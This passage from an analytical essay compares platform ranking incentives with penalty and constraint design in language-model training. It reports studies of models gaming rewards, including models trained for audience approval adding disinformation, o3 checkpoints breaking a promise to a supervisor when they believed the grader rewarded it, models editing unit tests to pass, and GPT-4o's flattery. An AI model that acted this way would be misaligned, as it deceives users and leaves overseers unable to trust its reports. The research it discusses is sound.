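Contract theory studies how an employer should reward work that it can only partly observe. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker with several tasks. If a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from another that the employer can't measure well, the best contract may offer weak rewards for every task, including those that are easy to measure. Ederer, Holden and Meyer summarise and build on this argument in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018).

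For a feed, attracting comments might be the easily measured task and checking facts the poorly measured one. By Holmström and Milgrom's argument, the platform should then reward comments less, even if it could count them perfectly. To weaken all the rewards at once, the platform would have to make reach depend less on the score, for instance by adding randomness, because halving every weight would leave the ranking unchanged. In the two-producer example, quadrupling the variance of the errors would cut gaming effort by 36%, but the better item would rank first 66% of the time instead of 79%.

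Ederer and colleagues consider randomising the weights themselves. Their worker has two tasks and privately knows which one is easier. If the employer announces equal rewards, the worker does only the easy task. Suppose the employer instead commits to tossing a coin after the work is done, and pays at a high rate β for one task and a lower rate kβ for the other. A worker who dislikes risk will do some of both, much as students cover the whole syllabus when they don't know the exam questions. The gap between effort on the easy task and effort on the hard one is

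ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where λ is how many times harder the hard task is and r measures dislike of risk. With λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, a worker with r = 4 puts 0.23 into the easy task and 0.19 into the hard one. At r = 1 the split is 0.31 and 0.12, and at r = 0.4 the worker ignores the hard task altogether.

An employer who randomises the weights must pay the worker more to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some openly announced contract does better than randomising if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer places too little value on balanced effort. Relying on risk aversion could be a problem for platforms, because a content farm with thousands of pages can spread its risk across them. Random weights would probably affect it less than they would affect a small publisher that depends on a few articles.

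The worker in this model also knows both possible pay rates and the odds of each. If a platform hides a fixed weight, producers are uncertain only until they work out the weight by testing posts. The theory therefore supports changing weights unpredictably more than it supports keeping them secret.

Immorlica and colleagues, by contrast, argue against secrecy, because publishing the ranking formula would make gaming easier and so raise the quality that users consume. In their model, producers must add quality to keep users who can see the clickbait, whereas the worker in Ederer and colleagues' model spreads effort to guard against unfavorable weights. The case for publishing is weaker where readers can't judge an item in advance. Even where they can, higher quality may come with so much clickbait that users don't benefit. Neither model fits a partial disclosure like X's.

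### Language models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as producers. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

For each training item, the model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the audience members, based on written biographies. One method trained the model to produce the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, "text feedback", also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the test messages for problems.

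The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is the percentage of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement. The other rows show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate: sales | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Win rate: elections | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Win rate: social media | 57.5% | 52.4% |
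| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that there were 80. In another, the model invented a silicone case for a watch.

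El and Zou's abstract reports relative increases, which make the changes sound larger. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of social media posts. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about four pitches in 1,024, with almost no gain in sales. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures appear to come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

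El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographics such as age and income instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19% and 18%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Social media disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen under text feedback but fell in the other three cases. The results for populism and misrepresentation are therefore the most reliable, though not everyone would count populism as misconduct.

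The gains in persuasion carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The test did not show whether false claims caused this preference. Neither audience faced consequences for its choices, whereas a real customer who received the wrong watch case could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou note that real users might punish fabricated claims, which would reduce the problem.

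The training rewarded popularity and included no penalty for deception, so the experiment shows what can happen when engagement is the whole objective. Telling a model to be truthful did not prevent the increases. El and Zou suggest using checks like GPT-4o's during training to suppress misbehaviour, but they warn that separate checks can't cover every way a model might misbehave.

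## Rewards and penalties in training language models

El and Zou rewarded their models for winning an audience but did not penalize deception. Developers who train chatbots often do subtract a penalty from the reward, so their objective has the same parts as a feed's ranking score.

| On a platform | In training a language model |
|---|---|
| Producer | Policy |
| Post | Answer |
| Engagement score, E | Reward model's output, r |
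| Integrity penalty, w·h | Cost term, λ·c |
| Detector | The classifier, rule or test that measures c |

Like a content producer, a language model can offset a penalty by earning more reward elsewhere, or reduce it by giving answers that have a lower measured cost but are just as harmful. Producers can also switch to a clean account, but this has no obvious counterpart in training, because a cost term usually applies to one answer at a time and doesn't depend on past ones.

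### A policy has no business of its own

BuzzFeed wanted traffic and the Polish party wanted votes before Facebook chose any ranking weights. Facebook could change which posts it rewarded, but not those goals. A language model in training, by contrast, has no revenue to protect and can't move to another platform. The developer picks the starting model and the prompts, can read the answers, and can retrain or delete the result.

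The economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Training for Alignment*. An incentive contract pays an agent to act against its own preferences, while training changes the preferences. In their model, a principal can train the agent only in some situations, and the agent carries its altered preferences into the others. The best training in this model usually over-corrects. By that logic, a developer who wanted less flattery might train for answers a little blunter than it wanted, so that the model would be about right in situations the training didn't cover.

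In this model, an easily changed agent helps if the principal knows which preferences the agent could end up with and those include full agreement with the principal. Otherwise, it can do harm.

The developer's control doesn't prevent gaming, though, because gaming can happen without intent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many copies of a model, keep those whose actions earned a reward and drop the rest. If an automated scorer checks only whether the task was completed, it rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the system to stop. Feeds select in the same way, so a publisher who happens to write provocative posts rises in the ranking even without ever having thought about it.

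Selection can also spread traits that nobody rewarded. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded only the quality of an action and gave some actions an unrelated trait. The trait became more common when better actions tended to have it and less common when worse actions did. If no action had the trait at the start, it could not appear later.

How common a behaviour is at the start also matters in real training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to forecast which behaviours will spread. Its inputs are how often the model already shows a behaviour and how much more or less reward that behaviour earns than the alternatives. With one constant fitted on a single run, the forecasts of reward gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. With the same constant and measurements taken before training,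 the equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different rewards. Facebook had no comparable forecast for its publishers, but a developer could use one to find a badly chosen penalty before paying for the training run.

### Do models learn to aim at the grader?

A model might go further and learn to work out what is rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores it. It would then be more like a publisher studying Facebook's algorithm. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this *reward-seeking*, which means reasoning about what will score well and acting on it, and distinguishes it from *reward-hacking*, which means taking actions that score well but that the designers did not intend. A game-playing system that drove a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, although it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides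 not to rig a coding test because it expects a grader to detect it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as the designers wanted.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one give the same answers as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals in which OpenAI's grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both styles were equally correct, so the difference between the copies' code showed how much the model favored the grader's preference over the users'.

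The team applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against all three. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

They then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

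| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a task with an incentive to falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under a grader that rewarded honesty would have concluded that training had improved it.

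Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found none that accounted for the results. The small changes in the comparisons without the grader are also evidence against better absorption. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

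The o3 evidence still comes from one run, mostly on short coding tasks. In a first attempt to repeat the result elsewhere, a course project called *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the method was applied to checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, and the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the documents may not have had their intended effect on it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own recipe many times, and they warn that this makes a null result on a new model hard to interpret. I think the o3 result is probably real, but it is too early to say how general it is.

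Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is a reason to expect reward seeking in some models more than others. As a rough illustration, if a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of training evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind gets 10 rounds of practice, while the habit of working out what will score well could get all 1,000.

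If models do learn this habit, penalties become less reliable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark's team, describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. A penalty on such a model may mostly teach it which situations the penalty covers. The team offers this as a hypothesis about alignment training in general and has not yet shown that it happens.

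### The penalty on drifting from the starting model

One common penalty doesn't try to measure harm at all. It measures how far the policy has moved from the model that training started with, on the theory that a reward model is most trustworthy on the kind of answers it has already seen. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For a given prompt,

KL = Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability. KL is zero if the two are identical and grows as they separate. Training then maximises the average of

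r − β·KL

where β (beta) is the weight on drift. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(r/β)

so an answer gains when its reward is high, but from a base set by the starting model.

Suppose that a fraction p₀ of the starting model's answers use some exploit, that the exploit earns Δ more reward than any other answer, and that all the others earn the same. If the trained policy uses it a fraction p of the time, the objective is, apart from a constant,

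p·Δ − β·{p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)]}

Setting the slope to zero gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + Δ/β

Only the ratio of Δ to β matters. For an exploit that starts at one answer in a thousand, the results are:

| Reward advantage, Δ | Weight on drift, β | Share of answers using the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 96% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the exploit makes up 96% of answers. Raising β to 5 nearly eliminates it, but an exploit with five times the reward advantage Δ brings the share back to 96%. The exploit reaches half of all answers when Δ is 6.9 times β. Each further tenfold reduction in the exploit's starting probability p₀ adds only 2.3 to that multiple, so initial rarity provides less protection than one might expect.

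In this example, KL is at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9, when every answer uses the exploit, so the drift penalty can't exceed about 6.9β. The reward has no such limit, so a large enough reward advantage will always outweigh the penalty at a fixed β. Similarly, Facebook's billion-point posts still ranked high after their scores were halved.

A higher β also limits good changes. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers are clearer than the rest and that clarity earns 2 extra points. At β = 1, training raises their share to 45%, but at β = 5 only to 14%. The developer can calculate KL from the two models' probabilities, so rewording can't evade it as it might evade a detector. But the KL penalty is the same for a move towards clarity and an equally large move towards fraud.

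### Rare, extreme errors

The exploit in the example had to appear in most of the model's answers before it did much damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a worse possibility, in which the policy gives an answer whose reward is far too high, but does so too rarely to increase KL much. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

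They split the reward into true value and error, r = V + X, and ask how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Their proof uses a policy that picks answers with errors above t with probability c/t. These answers add about t × c/t = c to the average reward, whatever t is. The next table shows this calculation for c = 10 and two invented error distributions.

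| Error threshold, t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if the starting model's chance is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL if the chance is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy gains 10 points of reward with almost no drift, and it could gain 1,000 points in the same way with a still larger t. With a light tail, the drift stays at about 10, so the penalty still works.

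Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies reach any reward you like with almost no drift from the starting model, and they extend this result to language models. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some of these policies are no more useful than the starting model. They also prove that when value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, lowering β, the weight on the drift penalty, makes the best policy's true value as high as you like.

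Neither theorem shows what will happen in practice. The bad policies exist, but training may never find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and drift would more likely grow together. The reassuring theorem assumes that value and error are independent, which they say seems false for real reward models. For instance, if raters tend to overrate long, confident answers, error depends on features that also affect value.

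They then looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also had Starling score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on the random strings, which were ambiguous.

Random samples seldom reach the extremes, so they also searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the Llama model had almost no chance of producing it. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward but incur a KL divergence of 13.35, so this would be worthwhile only if β were below about 0.0014.

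These reward models therefore did not show the errors that the theorem requires. That is good evidence about two fairly small models, but weaker evidence about the signals developers use now. A more persistent search might have found something worse, and a light-tailed total reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving it. Kwa and colleagues also conclude, more usefully I think, that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why this kind of training has worked as well as it has, since it guarantees so little when rewards are wrong.

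### Capping the reward

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. If no answer can receive a reward above B, an answer that appears 1% of the time can add at most 1% of B to the average. But the developer must cap the reward for each answer, not just the average. If only the average is capped, a heavy-tailed policy can still approach the cap through a few extreme answers, with almost no drift and almost no improvement.

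A cap works against ordinary exploits only if β is also large enough. To keep our one-in-a-thousand exploit below 1% of answers, β must be at least B/2.3, which is 4.3 for a maximum advantage of 10. If the reward is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, β = 0.43 is enough, but at β = 0.1 an exploit that always passes a test the model would otherwise fail reaches 96% of answers.

Models trained by Redwood exploited a capped reward of this kind. Redwood rewarded them for code that passed unit tests, and they learned to edit the tests. No answer could score higher than a pass, but a fraudulent pass scored the same as an honest one. The cap limits how much a model can gain from a false score, but the developer still has to make the test harder to rig.

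### Penalties on answer length

Raters and reward models often favour longer answers, so training can lead to padding. Developers sometimes respond with a cost term for length, measured in tokens:

r − λ·L

where L is the number of tokens and λ the charge for each. Length is easy to count, and a model can't disguise 500 tokens as 100. But the developer usually cares about padding rather than length, and this formula charges a useful step as much as an empty phrase.

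A hypothetical model facing a hard problem can either reason for 8,000 tokens, with a 60% chance of a correct answer, or guess in 100 tokens, with a 5% chance. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The table gives the average score under three rules.

| Rule | Long reasoning | Quick guess |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.0001 per token | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Subtract 0.00002 per token | 0.44 | 0.05 |
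| Subtract 0.0001 per token from correct answers only | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Under the first rule, the model scores higher by giving up on hard problems. A smaller penalty per token fixes this, but it also discourages padding less on easy problems, where 500 unnecessary tokens would lower the score by only 0.01. The last rule keeps the larger penalty and still favours reasoning, because a short wrong answer scores no better than a long one. It would also fail if a problem needed more than 10,000 tokens, because a correct answer would then score below zero. A developer could avoid that by capping the total penalty, or by penalising only the tokens beyond what other correct answers to the same problem needed.

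A length penalty can also conflict with other goals. A model might save tokens by leaving out a warning or an explanation of its uncertainty. A grader that checks only the final result would not detect the omission, and the shorter response would appear as better writing in the developer's figures.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The clearest public example of developers changing the balance between reward signals is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined many signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The relative weights of these signals shaped the resulting model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

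OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

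An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone weakening the primary signal on purpose. Suppose it scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the primary signal has all the weight, flattery loses by 1. If the developer gives user ratings 30% of the weight, the difference becomes

0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = +0.2

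and flattery wins. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting model that flatters in 5% of its answers, the share goes from practically zero to 28%. The primary signal still has more than twice the weight of the ratings, and it objects to flattery as much as before.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured flattery. In a trial, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added the same kind of feedback to training, so a model that had learned to earn approval would be expected to do well in the trial. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

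The case resembles Facebook's change to its engagement weights more than producers getting around a penalty. OpenAI changed what it rewarded, and training shifted the model to match. The company does not describe a separate penalty on flattery that the model learned to evade. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and Facebook's critics said something similar about comments and reactions.

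This is also OpenAI's own account, written within days and described as an early assessment. OpenAI published neither the weights nor a test of each change by itself. The update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. Memory seemed to make flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. So we can't tell how much of the change in the model's behavior the ratings caused.

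The repair shows that a developer has much more control than a platform. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, and finished in about 24 hours. Facebook could restore an old set of ranking weights just as quickly, but it could not reverse the changes publishers had made over months of adapting to the new ones.

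OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch. Under that rule, good results in user trials can no longer make up for a failed behaviour test, though reviewers must still decide what counts as failing.

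## Fixed penalties compared with constraints

OpenAI's new launch rule works as a limit, and developers can also write limits into the training objective. With a fixed penalty of weight w, training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − w × average cost

With a *constraint*, it looks for the policy that maximises

average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. Setting w fixes the trade-off rate, and the developer learns only after training how much harm results. Setting d fixes the amount of harm and leaves the price in lost reward to be discovered.

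### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a requirement that nobody is willing to trade away. In their simplest example, training chooses a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimise the loss, cos x, while keeping a second quantity, sin x, at or below 0.5. As x grows, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1. The best choice is therefore the largest x that the limit allows, π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and the loss is about 0.87.

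A fixed penalty drops the limit and minimises cos x + w·sin x. The table gives this total at three points.

| Weight w | x = 0 | x = π/6 | x = π/2 | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.50 | π/2 |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.58 | π/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | 0 and π/2 tie |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |

Minimizing the total never gives π/6, whatever the weight. For every w, the total forms an arch over the interval, so its lowest point is at one end. A weight below 1 gives π/2, which has twice the permitted cost. A weight above 1 gives 0, which has no cost but a higher loss than necessary. A weight of 0.577 makes the slope zero at π/6, but π/6 is then the top of the arch and the worst choice in the interval.

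The right fixed weight does work if the loss and the cost are both convex (roughly, their graphs curve upwards or are straight). For example, let the loss be (x − 1)², the cost x and the limit 0.5. Minimising (x − 1)² + w·x gives x = 1 − w/2, so w = 1 gives x = 0.5, exactly the limit. This weight is the problem's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the best achievable loss falls as the limit loosens. But w = 0.5 gives x = 0.75, which breaks the limit, and w = 1.5 gives x = 0.25, which is further below the limit than necessary. The developer seldom knows the right weight without solving the constrained problem first.

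Chatbot training is closer to the convex case than the cosine example suggests, because a policy can randomise. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average cost of 0.5 and an average loss of only 0.5. If training could reach every possible policy, an objective with a KL penalty and an achievable limit on average cost would be convex, and some fixed weight on cost would give the same policy as the limit.

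That weight would still depend on the rewards. The earlier exploit starts at one answer in a thousand and earns 10 extra points. With β = 1, an extra penalty of 7.7 points per use holds it to 1% of answers. If the model finds a version that earns 15 extra points, the same penalty lets it spread to 60%, and holding it to 1% would take a penalty of 12.7 points.

### Letting the weight move

The *Lagrangian method* searches for the right weight during training. The weight, now called λ, usually starts at zero. The software adjusts the model to improve reward − λ × (cost − d), measures the cost, and then updates the weight:

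new λ = old λ + η × (cost − d), or zero if that is negative

where η (eta) is a step size. The weight rises while the model breaks the limit and falls when there is slack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same rule to GRPO, a training method that scores several answers to one prompt against each other.

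In the convex example, suppose η = 1 and the model fully adapts to each new weight. At λ = 0 the model chooses x = 1, which is 0.5 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.5. The model moves to 0.75, λ rises to 0.75, and the model moves to 0.625. The steps keep halving, and x approaches 0.5 as λ approaches 1.

With η = 4, λ alternates between 0 and 2 forever, while x alternates between 1 and 0. The average of x is exactly 0.5, but no single version of the model is any good. The usual remedy is damping, an extra term that makes λ respond to changes in the violation as well as its size. In the cosine example, the plain method oscillated or got stuck at an end point, but with enough damping Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

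They also showed that finding a suitable fixed penalty weight can take several training runs. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. After five more runs, each narrowing the range of weights, they reached 50.5% and accepted it as close enough. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run.

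These seven runs are weaker evidence than they seem. The second run already met the limit, and its training accuracy of 99.97% matched the densest network's. The other five only brought the network closer to the limit, with no real benefit in the reported accuracies.

Their other main test is more persuasive. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving one class an average probability of at least 70%. The team tried 20 values between 0 and 100 as fixed weights, then used the same values as step sizes. No fixed weight came within a percentage point of the target. The closest reached 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The team acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight between 1 and 2.15, two consecutive values they tried. But the largest successful step size was more than 40,000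 times the smallest, so choosing one takes little care. The constrained method added about 5% to training time in this test and under 2% in the digits test.

### Requirements that weaken unnoticed

Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability doesn't depend on these tests. Lowering the penalty weight w relaxes a requirement, but it looks like routine tuning and leaves no stated level to check the result against. Raising the limit d from 1% to 2% visibly changes the specification. Facebook's cut to Sparing Sharing fits this argument, but the company's promise about political groups shows that a stated limit can also weaken without anyone noticing.

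Ramirez and colleagues consider five objections to their view. Some quantities are preferences with no natural threshold, and for those they recommend penalties. Fixed penalties are also convenient and often good enough, but they don't accept either as a reason to soften a firm requirement. The last two objections are that constrained training can be unstable, especially when it estimates costs from small batches of data, and that a model that meets a limit in training may break it on new data. They reply, correctly, that penalties don't remove either problem. But a stated limit can mislead people in a way that a penalty weight can't, because they may assume that a model that met the limit in training will also meet it in deployment.

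### The crash rate implied by a penalty

A weight is easier to judge in ordinary units. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, converted the rewards in published research on self-driving cars into crash rates. They compared three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. If a car that sets off succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and staying parked are equally good when

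G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the total reward for the outcome. Rearranging gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

One reward function, for crossing a road junction, gave 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing took 4 seconds and covered 20 metres, and that a parked car waited out the 20-second time limit. Success then earns 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1 and staying parked −1, so

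p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

This is about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Adding the half-crossing before the crash makes 5.56 crossings of 0.02 km each, or about 0.11 km. Driving therefore earns more reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 110 metres.

Knox and colleagues could compare driving with staying parked for nine reward functions. Seven, including one for a racing game, scored a trip that ended in a crash above staying parked, so no crash rate would have made parking the better choice. In one case, the car earned a point per metre, and driving 500 metres before crashing scored 501, against 0 for staying parked. Under the strictest of the nine, driving scored higher than parking unless the car crashed more than once every 1.02 km. That crash rate is about 2,000 times the one that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers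 aged 16 and 17. Their calculation for the strictest function lists a crash score of −515.71, but the function actually gives about −2,342, which is the score needed to get 1.02 km.

The junction car's crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 for the car to match even the drunk teenagers. Few designers would guess that number. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error.

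These figures don't predict how often a trained car would crash, since avoiding a crash usually still raises its score. A very large penalty could also teach a poor driver never to set off. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver, or using a small penalty at first and raising it as the driving improves. Setting a limit of one crash per million kilometres would express the requirement directly. But showing with 95% confidence that a car meets it would take about three million kilometres of driving without a crash.

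### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the Lagrangian method to chatbots. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. The team wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin.

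"Safe RLHF" describes training Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds with a constraint on harmfulness. On the paper's own test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time. The constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, because each round also added new data and, from the second round, prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

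The Safe RLHF team also compared their method with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than Safe RLHF. This is reasonable evidence that a moving weight works better than a fixed one, though the team didn't test any weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

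### Average limits and rare severe harm

When a limit applies to the average harm score, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 999 answers score −1 and one scores 999, the average is zero, so the model meets a limit of zero. One remedy is to limit *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as the average over the worst share of outcomes. In this example, the worst 1% of answers have an average score of 99, so the model would fail a CVaR limit of zero.

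In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a constraint that compares a model's whole range of costs with that of its starting model. They tested seven versions on a small Qwen model, and most of these gave extra weight to the worst answers. With Safe RLHF, 93% of answers were judged safe, compared with 88% to 97% for the new versions. The cost model used in training also judged the answers, so the results show how well each method satisfied the measure it was trained on.

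The differences were smaller in an independent check on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version, which had scored 97%, less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of pairs and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The CVaR version was also less helpful. Another version, which gave steadily more weight to worse answers, was judged less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of pairs and more harmful in 19.9%, and was about as helpful.

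The unweighted version of the new constraint adds up improvements over the starting model without subtracting anything that got worse, so it can be met even when part of the range gets worse. If costs fell by 11 points across 99% of the range, the total would be 10.89, which exceeds the required 10 however bad the worst 1% became. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if no part of the range gets worse, and say that training typically comes close to meeting this condition.

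*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training to meet the limit, including those tried only to gather information, which matters if the system deals with real people while it learns. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates answers.

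### A fixed weight above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed weight but apply it only to the excess over the limit:

average reward − w × max(0, average cost − d)

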